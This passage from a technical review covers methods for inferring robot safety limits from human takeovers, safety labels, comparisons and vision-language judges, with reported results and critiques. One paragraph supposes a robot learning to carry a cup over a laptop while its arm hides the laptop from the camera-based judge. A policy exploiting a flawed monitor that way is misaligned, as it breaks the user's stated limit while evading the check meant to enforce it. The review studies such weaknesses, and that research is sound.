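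Further tests used a trained policy in place of the person. The full method succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 42% for imitation alone and 4% for the forecast preferences alone. A cruder predictor that assumed all other traffic stood still lowered the success rate only to 78%. But all experiments were simulated, and Cai and colleagues assume that the person always knows and demonstrates the best action.

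### Allowing for late reactions

People do not always take over in time. Suppose an arm accelerates towards a user who wants it to stay below 0.25 m/s. If the arm accelerates at 0.2 m/s² and the user takes half a second to react after it passes that speed, it is moving at 0.35 m/s when they take over. An algorithm that treats the speed at the takeover as the limit would allow the robot to move 40% too fast.

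Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, found that such delays arose naturally in their experiments, either because the supervisor did not react in time or because they waited to see whether the robot would recover by itself. A policy trained on late takeovers learns how to escape a crash without learning to avoid the drift that led to it. In a test with a simulated humanoid and a simulated supervisor, HG-DAgger's average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones, using datasets of equal size.

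An earlier method, expert intervention learning (EIL), treats the states just before a takeover as bad and most others as good. Long delays make this unreliable, because the original mistake may fall outside the chosen window and harmless actions may fall inside it. Zhu and colleagues instead ask the person how late each takeover was, on a scale from 1 for a minor mistake to 4 for a takeover that could not prevent a crash. They then learn a cost in these steps:

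1. Divide the recorded runs into segments of fixed length, and mark those that ended in a takeover.
2. Assume that a segment with a takeover had a higher total cost than one without, as long as its lateness level is at least as high.
3. Fit a cost for each step to these comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model.
4. Also train the cost on the person's own actions with random noise added, so that the cost equals the size of the noise.
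5. Train the policy to imitate the person where they were in control and to keep the learned cost low everywhere.

The condition in step 2 reflects how much the person was tolerating. A level-1 takeover might follow a small mistake, while a level-3 segment without a takeover could contain a worse mistake that the person let pass, so the algorithm does not compare the two.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method with human experts on three simulated driving tasks. The table gives the share of runs that ended because the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

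| Task | Zhu and colleagues | HG-DAgger | EIL | Ordinary comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 34% | 85% | 100% | 83% |
| Roundabout | 24% | 36% | 30% | 32% |
| Intersection | 40% | 45% | 44% | 46% |

The large improvement on the highway came with more than 2,200 takeovers, far more than a household user would put up with. It also depended on the person's lateness ratings. When the researchers replaced these with preset levels, the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. Leaving out step 4 raised it to 99%. At the intersection, the method's lead was only four to six percentage points, or between one and two standard deviations.

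In this model, a person takes over when the cost accumulated over a recent window exceeds their tolerance. The tolerance is therefore a kind of budget, which rises when people are distracted or trust the robot. The method uses the lateness ratings to order segments by cost but does not try to recover the user's limit. Step 4 sets the zero point of the cost at what the expert would do, but a user may accept a much higher cost.

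### The timing of a correction

Wang and Fitzgerald treat the moments before a correction as a separate source of preferences. The data include 876 corrections from 120 people who supervised a real Kinova arm as it picked up and placed objects. For each correction, they construct comparisons from both before and after the interruption.

When a person interrupts a robot to correct it, the corrected path should be better than the one the robot had planned. Wang and Fitzgerald divide both paths into 30 matching points and assume that the corrected path is better at each of them. The robot's behaviour presumably got worse until the person stepped in, so each moment before the interruption should be better than the next. An alternative assumption is that it first improved and then got worse. A neural network learns to give each moment a value that agrees with these comparisons.

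They then used the learned values to predict when the person would step in. In one set of tests, predictions from values based on steady decline were off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.11 seconds for the rise-and-fall version and 1.18 seconds for values learned only from the corrected paths. The corrected paths were better for working out where the person wanted the object to go. A model that combined them with steady decline did well at both tasks, including with people whose corrections it had not seen in training.

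Assuming a steady decline is convenient when people react late, because nobody has to identify the exact moment when the robot went wrong. But this assumption also penalizes harmless movements early in the run. An average error of nearly a second is also long for a safety limit, because an arm moving at 0.25 m/s covers more than 20 cm in that time. Wang and Fitzgerald did not use the learned values to control the arm, so the study does not show whether doing so would reduce the number of corrections people have to make.

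## Inferring limits from safety labels and comparisons

A takeover shows only roughly when a user objected, because people react late and differ in how much they tolerate before stepping in. A more direct method is to show the user a finished run and ask whether it stayed within the limit. The answer is a safety label, a yes-or-no judgement about a trajectory or a single state.

### How a label fixes the zero point

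The three users in the earlier example all preferred handover A to handover B, although their limits differed. One label per handover is enough to tell the users apart, because the first accepts both handovers, the second accepts only A, and the third rejects both.

Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, treat a safety label as a comparison with an imaginary trajectory whose cost is exactly at the limit. They set the learned cost Ĉ of that trajectory to 0. The Bradley-Terry model then gives

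P(τ is safe) = σ(0 − Ĉ(τ)) = 1 / (1 + exp Ĉ(τ))

Under the model, a run with a learned cost of −2 has a 0.88 probability of being safe. Adding 5 to every learned cost would not change any comparison between two real runs, but it would raise this run's cost to 3 and lower its probability of being safe to 0.05. If the user had labelled the run safe, the training loss would rise from 0.13 to 3.05, so training on the labels fixes the zero point of the cost scale.

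A safety label shows only which side of the limit a run is on. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) illustrate this limitation in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*. If safety depends linearly on the state, a few numeric scores, even noisy ones, let an algorithm extrapolate to states it has not seen, but yes-or-no labels leave everything between the last safe example and the first unsafe one undecided. For example, if a user accepts a handover at 0.15 m/s and rejects one at 0.35 m/s, the limit could be anywhere between those speeds.

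Their algorithm, SABRE, queries the user about the undecided region without the robot entering it. It keeps every candidate safety rule consistent with the labels so far, and the robot takes only actions that all of these rules permit. The robot seeks out states where some of the rules permit an action and others forbid it, and between episodes the algorithm queries the user about that action. In the cup example, the arm would keep to 0.15 m/s and the user would judge whether 0.25 m/s would have been too fast. If each answer halved the remaining range, five answers would narrow it from 0.2 m/s to less than 0.01 m/s.

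Bennett and colleagues prove that the robot never takes an unsafe action during training if the true rule is among the candidates, the labels are correct and the robot starts with one policy known to be safe, such as standing still. This guarantee requires the user to judge actions they have not seen. That may be easy when a cleaning robot is at the top of a staircase, but it is harder when the user recognises "too fast" only as it happens.

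### Finding the unsafe steps in a labelled run

Labelling every state is slow, so a user would rather label a whole run. The algorithm then has to work out which steps made the run unsafe. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) addresses this with Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF). The algorithm divides a run into segments, and the user watches the run and labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it. RLSF learns a cost of 0 or 1 for each step from these labels.

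The natural model multiplies the probabilities that the individual steps are safe. In a 500-step segment, however, a probability of 0.99 per step gives a product of only 0.007, and in practice training on such products was unstable. RLSF instead gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for a step approaches

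P(step is safe) = (appearances in safe segments) / (appearances in all segments)

RLSF gives a step a cost of 1 if fewer than half of the segments containing it are safe. A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so it always gets a cost of 1, but harmless steps can get one too. Suppose the arm picks up the cup in all ten recorded runs and moves too fast near the person in six of them. Picking up the cup then appears in four safe runs and six unsafe ones, so RLSF gives it a cost of 1.

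These mistakes are all on the side of caution. Chirra and colleagues prove that, if the labels are correct and cover every state, a policy within budget on the learned cost is also within budget on the true cost. However, the robot may avoid harmless behaviour. A policy that enters a wrongly permitted region soon receives labels that correct the error, but one that avoids a wrongly penalised region collects no new labels there, so the mistake can persist. Chirra and colleagues suspect that this effect contributed to overcautious policies when they kept only recent feedback.

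To save the user's time, RLSF requests labels only for runs that contain enough unfamiliar states, so requests become less frequent as training goes on. In one test with about 2,000 labelled runs per method, this worked better than choosing runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

Labels on complete runs were enough for several simple limits. In one task, the simulated robot HalfCheetah had to stay below a speed limit. RLSF used about 4,100 labels, one per run, and the robot broke the limit in 0.06% of steps. It earned a return of 2,113, compared with 2,787 for the best run of a standard algorithm that knew the true cost. The learned cost could also transfer to another robot. On a navigation task, a cost learned with a simple robot called Point, without inputs about the robot's own body, kept a more complex robot called Doggo within budget. Doggo earned a return of 1.20, compared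 with 1.45 using the true cost.

Brief collisions with small obstacles were harder to locate within a run, so Chirra and colleagues used single-step segments for the navigation and driving tasks. On one task, the labeller, a program that knew the true cost, had to judge about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps each, or nearly eight million steps. RLSF also needs someone else to set the budget, because it learns which steps count as breaches but not how many to allow.

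### Separate models for the task and the limit

Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) came from work on language models. According to Li and colleagues, people compared a model's answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model, and the harmlessness comparisons train a cost model, with safety labels marking the cost model's zero point. A constrained algorithm then maximises the learned reward while keeping the learned cost within its limit.

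For a robot, this would mean asking separately which handover was better and which was safer, and then whether each one was acceptable. But Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, argue that the procedure suits language models better than robots, because errors in the two learned models compound over many steps of continuous movement and the constrained training that follows can be unstable.

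### Why the right ranking can give the wrong average

Another difficulty arises even if the cost model predicts every comparison and label correctly. Suppose a robot has a budget of 20 and completes ten runs.

| | Nine ordinary runs | One bad run | Average | Within the budget of 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 10 each | 150 | 24 | No |
| Learned cost | 10 each | 30 | 12 | Yes |

The learned model ranks the runs correctly and puts the bad run on the correct side of the limit. But it estimates an average of 12 for a policy whose true average is 24, so a constrained algorithm that relies on this model would leave the policy unchanged or let it take more risks.

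Li and colleagues argue that the plain Bradley-Terry model tends to make this mistake. True costs often have a heavy tail, with a few runs having far higher costs than the rest, because one collision can leave a robot in a position where more collisions follow. The plain model learns costs that are spread more symmetrically, probably in part because raising the cost of a run it already correctly classifies as unsafe barely reduces the loss. Once such a run's learned cost is 10 above the limit, the loss on its label is less than 0.0001.

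The user's comparisons and labels may not contain the missing information. If the bad run's cost had been 50 instead of 150, the true average would have been 14, which is within the budget, but a user who always picks the lower-cost run would have given the same answers. Labels fix the zero point but don't determine how far beyond it the worst runs lie.

Each safety label shows whether a single run stayed within the budget, but the training problem limits the average across runs. A chance constraint, which limits the share of unsafe runs, would avoid this mismatch because the labels measure that share directly (one run in ten here). However, chance constraints are harder to train with.

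### Raising the cost of unsafe runs

Li and colleagues keep the average-cost constraint and change the cost model. Their method, preference-based constrained reinforcement learning (PbCRL), trains it on the sum of three losses. The first is the usual Bradley-Terry loss for comparisons, with lower costs preferred. The second uses the safety labels, where ε is 1 for a safe run and 0 for an unsafe one:

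loss = −Σ [ε log σ(−Ĉ(τ)) + (1 − ε) log σ(Ĉ(τ) − δ)]

Without δ, this would be the ordinary loss for labels. A positive δ creates a dead zone just above the limit. The loss penalises the model for placing unsafe runs there, so training pushes their learned costs higher. For an unsafe run with a learned cost of 3, the upward push has a strength of 0.05 without the dead zone and 0.12 with δ = 1. Li and colleagues prove that, from the same starting point, the dead zone gives every unsafe run a higher learned cost at every later training step, which makes the upper tail of the learned costs heavier.

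The heavier tail produced by the dead zone is not necessarily accurate, because the dead zone adds the same δ whether a run was slightly or far over the limit. The correction is the right size only if δ is chosen well.

The third loss rewards the model for spreading its costs out:

loss = −ζ · Var(Ĉ) / H

Var(Ĉ) is the variance of the learned costs in a batch, H is the entropy of the comparison answers, and ζ is a small weight. If all runs had nearly the same cost, the policy would get little guidance about which behaviour to change. On the Goal navigation task, raising ζ from 0 to 0.001 increased the final return from 20.7 to 23.4 with almost no change in the final cost, but setting it to 0.01 reduced the return to 6.5.

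Training has two stages:

1. The cost model learns from comparisons and labels collected in advance, with δ fixed.
2. The policy trains against this model, using a multiplier to keep the average learned cost at or below 0. At intervals, the labeller judges a small batch of new runs, and the algorithm updates both the cost model and δ.

The second stage calibrates δ by comparing the share of runs that the model scores above 0 with the share that the labeller calls unsafe. If the labeller calls 20 out of 100 runs unsafe and the model scores only 12 above 0, the model underestimates the risk. The algorithm changes δ to reduce the squared difference between these two violation rates.

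This calibration can correct a misplaced limit, but it would not correct the error in the ten-run example, where the model and the labeller both reject one run in ten. Their rejection rates already match, even though the average is wrong by half.

### Results with a simulated labeller

Li and colleagues tested PbCRL on six simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark. In the three hardest, the robot must drive to a target, push an object to a target or press the correct button, and each collision incurs a cost. The plain model in the table is the type of cost model used in Safe RLHF, adapted for robots.

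| Task and budget | | True cost known | PbCRL | Plain model | RLSF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 20 | Cost | 20.70 | 18.50 | 26.97 | 8.20 |
| | Return | 23.50 | 23.41 | 24.26 | 5.78 |
| Push, 35 | Cost | 36.17 | 34.86 | 41.85 | 20.05 |
| | Return | 4.77 | 3.20 | 4.09 | 1.07 |
| Button, 40 | Cost | 38.25 | 37.51 | 50.78 | 4.26 |
| | Return | 8.96 | 8.73 | 9.01 | −2.01 |

The plain model exceeded the budget on all three tasks, although its learned cost on Goal averaged 0.12, almost exactly at the limit. On Button, it classified 82% of runs correctly, slightly more than PbCRL's 80%, but still exceeded the budget by more than a quarter. A designer who compared the models only on classification accuracy would have chosen the worse one. The differences were smaller on the three locomotion tasks, where the robots had to stay below a speed limit, and the plain model stayed within the budget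 on one.

The results depend on δ. On Goal, the true cost was 28.05 without a dead zone, 27.46 with δ = 0.1, 18.50 with δ = 1 and 16.49 with δ = 2. The researchers could see that 1 was the best starting value because the simulator reports the true cost, which isn't available in a user's home. Later labels help with this problem, since a cost model trained only on the first batch of answers led to a true cost of 22.70, over the budget.

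RLSF stayed well below the budget on Goal but earned only a quarter of the return. Chirra and colleagues had reported much better results on a similar task with a budget of 40, a return of 24.65 at a cost of 35.08, but they had labeled every step. Li and colleagues appear to have labeled longer stretches, and RLSF becomes too cautious with such labels. Their comparison is therefore a fair test of sparse feedback, but it does not show how well RLSF works with the detailed labels it needs.

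A program, rather than a person, compared and labelled all of these robot runs using the true costs and budgets. It answered 20,000 queries per task, 18,000 of them before policy training began. A person would need 17 to 28 hours to answer 20,000 queries at the three to five seconds each that contractors took for short clips in the 2017 experiments, and complete runs take longer to watch. The first batch of runs came from an agent trained with the constrained algorithm used as the benchmark, apparently with the true cost available, so it probably included many examples close to the limit. A user starting from scratch would not have such an agent.

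Li and colleagues state that their method assumes feedback without noise or inconsistency. In a separate test, they added errors to the answers and measured the distance between the learned and true distributions of cost on Goal. With no errors, the distance was 16.8 for PbCRL and 42.7 for the plain model. With 10% errors, it was 36.8 and 60.1. With 30% errors, PbCRL's distance was slightly larger than the plain model's, at 82.8 compared with 79.6. They did not report how these errors affected the robot's true cost.

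### A limit shared by people with different goals

One user may never give thousands of answers, but many users together could. They will want different things from a robot, though they may agree about what is unsafe. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract the shared limit from ordinary comparisons, without safety labels. They assume that user z judges each step by

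r(s, a, z) = r_user(s, a, z) + r_share(s, a)

The first term describes the user's own goal. The second term, which is the same for all users, is −K for an unsafe action and 0 otherwise.

Their first theorem gives a condition under which the shared limit survives when an algorithm fits one reward model to everyone's answers. For trajectories of L steps, the condition is

K > 2L · max |r_user|

If the penalty K for an unsafe action is large enough, no difference in personal goals can outweigh it, so every user prefers every safe trajectory to every unsafe one. With unlimited data, the learned model ranks them the same way. If personal rewards lie between −1 and 1 and trajectories have 100 steps, K must exceed 200. Lin and Brown used K = 10 in their experiments because larger penalties made it harder for the simulated robots to explore. This value is far below what the theorem requires for at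 least some of their tasks, so the experiments test whether the idea works even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The second theorem concerns what else the model learns. When users disagree, a Bradley-Terry model fitted to all their answers ranks each trajectory by how often it would win against a randomly chosen alternative, averaged over the users. A group that supplies most of the data therefore has the most influence. Let T be the number of trajectories. For each pair that users disagree about, count the trajectories that the largest group ranks between the two, and let N be the smallest such count. If the group's share p of the data satisfies

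p > (T − 1) / (N + T)

then the learned ranking is exactly that group's ranking. With ten trajectories and N = 0, a share above 90% is enough. The same calculation for a single pair gives a threshold of only 50% if the group ranks one trajectory first and the other last.

Suppose most households want the robot to put the cup on the table, a few want it in their hand, and nobody wants the arm to rush at them. A reward model fitted to all their answers would penalise rushing, but it would also favour the table. If an engineer added this reward to a new task, such as handing someone their glasses, the robot might move safely but put the glasses on the table instead of in the person's hand.

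The engineer would also have to choose a weight ω for the sum (1 − ω) · task reward + ω · learned reward. In simulations where one goal had ten times as much data as each of the others, a low ω produced many breaches, and a high ω kept the robot safe but made it do well only on tasks that resembled the majority's goal. Fixed penalties have the same problem, but it is worse here because the learned reward also reflects other people's goals.

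### Combining skills instead of rewards

Lin and Brown address this problem by learning a set of skills from the crowd and letting the robot combine them. Each skill is a policy that pursues the goal of one kind of user while respecting the shared limit.

1. A neural network reads a set of 16 comparisons from one user and summarises that user's goal as a short code of four numbers.
2. A low-level policy learns to act as a user with any given code would prefer. One version, Safe-VPL, first learns a reward for each code, while another, Safe-CPL, trains the policy directly on the comparisons.
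3. The engineer freezes the low-level policy. For a new task, a high-level policy chooses a code at every step and trains on the task reward alone, with a penalty for codes unlike those in the crowd's data.

If every skill avoids unsafe actions, a robot that only switches between skills should avoid them too, and nobody has to choose ω. Lin and Brown tested this on six simulated tasks. In the table, a reward of 1 matches a method that knew the true safety reward, and a cost of 1 matches a policy trained only on the task.

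| | Reward, balanced data | Reward, imbalanced data | Cost, balanced data | Cost, imbalanced data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding rewards, average over ω | 1.07 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Safe-VPL | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Safe-CPL | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

The averages for adding rewards include results from some poor choices of ω. In the main comparison, with balanced data and ω = 0.5, adding rewards had a cost of only 0.05, but its reward fell to 0.82. The skills did not remove every breach. On a task with six randomly placed hazards, Safe-VPL still had 14% of the task-only policy's cost.

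Another comparison suggests that asking people directly about safety works better when a designer can do so. Adding a reward model trained only on safety comparisons to the task reward gave an average reward of 1.04 and a cost of 0.01. Lin and Brown's method is most useful for existing data that mixes people's goals with their limits.

The argument for combining skills holds for state-wise limits but not for budgets. Lin and Brown give an example with two steps and a budget of 1. One skill's only breach is at the first step, and the other's is at the second. Each skill stays within budget, but a robot that switches from the first to the second after one step has a total cost of 2. Using one skill for the whole episode avoids this but makes the robot less able to do new tasks. Switching could also break a state-wise limit if one skill leaves the arm moving too fast for the next to brake in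 time.

The shared limit may also be too loose for many users. Lin and Brown conclude that when users agree on what counts as a cost but tolerate different amounts of it, the crowd's consensus is the most permissive user's budget. If three people set their speed limits at 0.15, 0.25 and 0.4 m/s, they agree only that speeds above 0.4 m/s are too fast. A crowd could therefore supply a sensible outer limit for a new robot, and each owner's own labels could tighten it.

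These experiments also used a simulated labeller. Lin and Brown call it an open question whether real people's comparisons contain the shared structure that the method assumes. When they flipped some of the simulated answers at random, the robot's task performance hardly changed but its safety got worse, so an engineer who monitored only task performance would not notice the problem.

### Training the policy directly on labels

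PreSa, a method by Gong and colleagues, learns from recorded data in which people have compared segments for how well the robot did the task and labelled each segment safe or unsafe. It uses no reward or cost model and does not need comparisons about safety.

As in direct preference optimisation, the policy's own probabilities take the place of a learned score. Each segment gets a score u, which is high if the policy makes the segment more probable than a reference policy does. With y = 1 for a safe segment and y = −1 for an unsafe one, the probability that the policy classifies the segment correctly is σ(y · u). PreSa then solves

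minimise the comparison loss subject to E[σ(y · u)] ≥ q

where the engineer chooses q, and a multiplier adjusts the weight of the safety condition during training. The policy becomes more likely to repeat preferred and safe segments and less likely to repeat unsafe ones. Because all the data come from earlier recordings, the robot does not have to break the limit again while it trains.

On simulated control tasks with a simulated labeller, Gong and colleagues report that PreSa was at least as safe as methods given the true reward and cost. On simulated driving with feedback from real people, it completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than an adapted version of Safe RLHF.

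PreSa requires the policy to classify segments of old recordings correctly at a minimum rate, q, averaged over all segments. A policy can meet this constraint and still favour a few unsafe segments if it classifies the rest well enough. The user also can't set a budget for violations, because raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 makes training stricter but doesn't fix how many times the arm may exceed 0.25 m/s.

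## Limits stated in words and judged by vision-language models

Labels and comparisons require many answers from a user, while saying "keep the cup away from my laptop" takes two seconds. Users of general-purpose robots will probably state most of their limits this way, because they already give these robots tasks in words and the limits depend on the room and the people in it. *From Words to Safety* (Feng, Zhang and Bansal, 2025) gives the example of a nurse who tells a delivery robot to be quiet around a patient's bed, a rule that no manufacturer could programme in advance.

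The simplest approach is to add the limit to the VLA's instruction, but this is unreliable. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) found in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* that limits stated in words can have little effect on a VLA's actions. They suggest that a VLA may ignore such limits if its training data contained nothing like them. A high success rate does not guarantee safe behavior either. In *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), fifteen policies that succeeded at over 90% of tabletop tasks still behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of episodes.

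Constrained training and safety filters both need a formal condition. To get one from a spoken request, a system must translate the words into a cost function and then judge from camera images whether the cost applies.

### From the user's words to a cost

One possible cost for the laptop request is

c = 1 if the cup is less than 0.3 m from the laptop, and 0 otherwise

The user never mentioned 0.3 m. They also didn't say whether the rule covers an empty cup, or whether to measure the distance in a straight line or across the table. The choice of distance matters because a cup held 0.4 m directly above the keyboard satisfies the formula with straight-line distance, even though a spill would land on it.

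Feng and colleagues have a language model, GPT-4o, make such decisions by filling in a template with fields for the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, a maximum speed and a maximum turning speed. "Move slowly near the sofa" becomes an object and a speed cap. Their system is for robots that drive around, so the template assumes the robot itself must keep its distance and has no field for a carried object. If an arm used the same template, the cup would be left out, and the arm would have to keep away from the laptop even with an empty hand, so it could not close the lid.

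Vague requests leave more for the language model to decide. For "be extra careful near stairs", the system can combine a minimum distance from the stairs with a speed cap, but its formula counts the robot as safe if it satisfies either one. A user who wanted the robot to slow down and keep away would be guaranteed only one of the two.

In a test with 12 instructions, each tried five times, GPT-4o produced a correct constraint in 52 of 60 attempts. In the other eight, it asked the user for clarification, which is better than guessing. But the researchers chose the instructions, so the result does not show how often the template would match what an ordinary user meant.

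### From camera images to a violation

The robot then has to find the laptop. Feng and colleagues combine two image models. The first recognises objects by name but outlines them roughly, and the second outlines them accurately but does not match them to the user's words. They use a depth camera to place the outlined object on a map, and a safety filter keeps the robot out of the forbidden region or below the speed cap.

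In simulation, the robot respected the stated limit in at least 93% of trials for every type of request. It both respected the limit and reached the goal in 92% of trials with rules such as "avoid going beneath the table", but in only 60% with vague requests. These simulations assumed noise-free sensors. A real TurtleBot also obeyed "don't go under the standing desk" in a cluttered office. Feng and colleagues note that the system can fail by missing an object, losing track of the robot's position, or drawing an object's outline so large that the robot has nowhere left to go.

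When a robot arm carries a cup, the arm can also hide the laptop from the camera, and a closed laptop can look like a tray. Even a low error rate can make a budget impossible to meet. Suppose a program judges each of 100 camera frames and is wrong 5% of the time. A policy that never brings the cup too close will still have 5 frames flagged on average, so it cannot meet a budget of 2. Errors that follow a pattern are worse. If the program misses the laptop whenever the arm is in the way, the robot may learn to carry the cup over the laptop while its arm blocks the camera's view.

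Tabbara and colleagues use a single neural network for both translations. The network takes the camera images and the user's sentence as input and estimates whether a proposed action will lead to a violation. In simulated tasks such as stacking blocks and wiping a table, the resulting filter reduced violations and worked to some extent for limits it had not seen in training.

Training such a network requires examples of violations, and a distance formula cannot describe all of them. For example, a robot can topple a glass by pushing a box into it. Tabbara and colleagues therefore tested eleven vision-language models, which answer questions about images, as possible judges. They counted any disturbance of a named object as a violation, including one caused through another object. They also tested simpler skills that this judgement requires, such as identifying the object in the gripper and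 choosing the safer of two scenes. Accuracy alone would be a poor measure here, because 88.6% of the 5,000 simulated runs behind the test contained a violation, and a judge that always answered "unsafe" would be right that often.

### SafeVLA: five hazards written in advance

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, avoided both translations by writing the limits themselves and letting a simulator detect violations. They describe their work as the first systematic attempt to build safety constraints into a VLA. A mobile robot in simulated houses receives an instruction to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The limits come from five safety predicates, which are programs that output 1 for unsafe behaviour and 0 otherwise:

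- **Corners:** the robot collides with something in a confined space.
- **Blind spots:** it hits an object that it saw recently but no longer sees.
- **Fragile collections:** it disturbs something in a dense cluster of movable objects.
- **Critical points:** it disturbs an object that was already unstable, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches an object on a list of hazards, such as a gas canister.

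These programs depend on information available only in a simulator. To find unstable objects, for example, a program gives every object a tiny push, checks which ones move, and then puts everything back, which nobody could do in a real kitchen.

Each violation adds 1 to the cost. If a violation develops over several steps, only the last step receives that cost, so the robot gets little information about which steps caused the violation.

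A robot that never meets a hazard cannot learn to avoid it, so Zhang and colleagues set out to provoke unsafe behaviour. They drew on 150,000 generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 3D objects, and made sure the five hazards appeared often. When they trained the robot in single rooms without these hazards, its average cost on the search task rose from 1.85 to 5.01, and its success rate fell from 87% to 65%.

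Training starts from a VLA that has learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning then maximises the task reward, using an adjustable multiplier to keep the cost within a budget. The budget is 20% of the cost incurred by FLaRe, a version trained on the task reward alone. The limit therefore depends on how badly FLaRe behaved, not on what a user would accept.

The tests used houses the robot had not seen, and each episode lasted up to 600 steps. The last column of the table shows FLaRe trained with a fixed penalty.

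| Task | | SafeVLA | FLaRe | Fixed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | Success | 86.5% | 82.2% | 75.0% |
| | Cost | 1.85 | 12.36 | 4.76 |
| Pick up an object | Success | 92.8% | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| | Cost | 0.37 | 7.08 | 7.50 |
| Find and pick up | Success | 63.7% | 60.5% | 45.0% |
| | Cost | 8.08 | 43.36 | 18.19 |

The paper's main result is that total cost over the three tasks was 83.58% lower than FLaRe's. However, it gives the cost of the third task as 8.08 in one place and 8.98 in another. The limit is about 8.7 (20% of FLaRe's cost), so the robot stays within it if the first figure is correct and exceeds it if the second is.

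SafeVLA remained safer than FLaRe even on tasks designed to be impossible. Its average cost was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe, which kept colliding with things. Replacing words in the instruction with synonyms raised FLaRe's cost on the search task from 12.4 to 41.5, but SafeVLA's only from 1.9 to 2.5.

Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4 identify new kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA's total cost for five of these was 0.53, compared with 11.14 for FLaRe. The difference is weaker evidence of generalisation than it appears, because the original predicates already caught at least 95% of the same events.

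None of these limits depends on what the user says. For example, asking SafeVLA to keep the cup away from the laptop would not change its costs. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints apply uniformly, whatever the instruction, and that a violation counts the same however severe it is. They plan to develop constraints that adapt to language.

### ShieldVLA: scores from a vision-language model

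Without a simulator to detect when the robot is in danger, *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model with 8 billion parameters. Asking the model to rate a scene's safety from 1 to 10 gave poor results. Tayal and Nambi argue that this is because a single number mixes unrelated dangers and its scale drifts from scene to scene. They instead use a rubric, which is a set of narrow questions with a description for each level of the answer. For a small wheeled robot, the questions cover the distance to the nearest obstacle, whether the robot is heading towards it, whether they are touching, how much of the obstacle is hidden, and how much room is left to manoeuvre.

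The method works as follows:

1. Run the robot and record one yes-or-no label per episode for whether anything unsafe happened.
2. Have the vision-language model answer each question for every frame with a number from 0 to 1, and add up the answers using weights chosen by hand.
3. Fit a logistic curve that converts this total into a safety margin, which is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones.
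4. Train a second network, the critic, to estimate from these margins whether the robot can still avoid a violation, an idea from reachability analysis.
5. Where the critic's estimate is favourable, train the policy on the task reward alone. Elsewhere, train it only to get back to safety.

For the laptop, an engineer could write one question about how close the cup is, with weight 5, and another about whether it is above the keyboard, with weight 4. Answers of 0.6 and 0.3 give a total of 4.2. If the fitted curve is σ(total − 3), the frame has a 0.77 probability of being unsafe and a margin of −1.2. The user could provide the episode labels in step 1, as with the safety labels described earlier.

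Step 5 differs from SafeVLA, where the multiplier weighs cost against reward in every situation. *VLM-SAFE* (Qu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to driving. A vision-language model rates each recorded scene from 0 to 1, and a low rating weakens the push towards higher reward in that situation.

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA on five simulated tasks. They counted an episode as a success only if the robot finished the task without any violations, so SafeVLA's success rates are lower in their comparison than in the SafeVLA paper.

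| Task | SafeVLA success | ShieldVLA success | SafeVLA cost | ShieldVLA cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car among obstacles | 22% | 32% | 2.66 | 1.30 |
| Wheeled robot driving to a ball | 34% | 54% | 14.6 | 6.90 |
| Household search | 59% | 68% | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 34% | 49% | 8.98 | 5.50 |
| Franka arm reaching past a cylinder | 34% | 45% | 13.4 | 3.50 |

On average, the success rate was 0.13 higher. Tayal and Nambi also report 57% lower cost, but the reductions in the table average 47%. They appear to have calculated the 57% by counting ShieldVLA's cost on the first task as zero, which is the value in their text, although their results list it as 1.30.

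### How often the judging model is wrong

Tayal and Nambi measured the judging model with AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen unsafe frame as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

For the wheeled robot, the judge scored 0.512 on difficult frames near the boundary between safe and unsafe. Tayal and Nambi then showed pairs of frames that the judge had ranked wrongly to a much larger model, which proposed extra questions. Adding two of these questions raised the score to 0.608, which means the judge still ranked about 39% of pairs in the wrong order. On the household search task, it scored 0.548, so it ranked about 45% wrongly.

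The household figure probably understates the model's ability. Every frame from an unsafe episode counted as unsafe, including those recorded long before anything went wrong, so even a perfect judge would have been marked wrong on some frames. The published prompt for this task also begins with the statement that the simulator has detected a violation, which is untrue of most frames and may have distorted the answers.

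Such a weak judge may have trained a better robot because it does better on easy frames, which the test for the wheeled robot left out. The critic also combines many frames, so some errors may cancel. But the wheeled robot did about as well with a smaller judging model, which scored between 0.50 and 0.55 on the difficult frames. The robot's success rate was 56% and its cost was 7.59, compared with 54% and 6.90 with the larger model. A robot's good results are therefore poor evidence that its judge can recognize danger.

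Another comparison suggests that the rubric mainly helped the robots finish their tasks. When Tayal and Nambi replaced the scores with a simple collision signal, the wheeled robot's success rate fell from 54% to 31%, but its cost also fell, from 6.90 to 2.80. The Franka arm showed the same pattern. On the two household tasks, however, the rubric lowered the cost.

### SafeDojo: practising inside a video model

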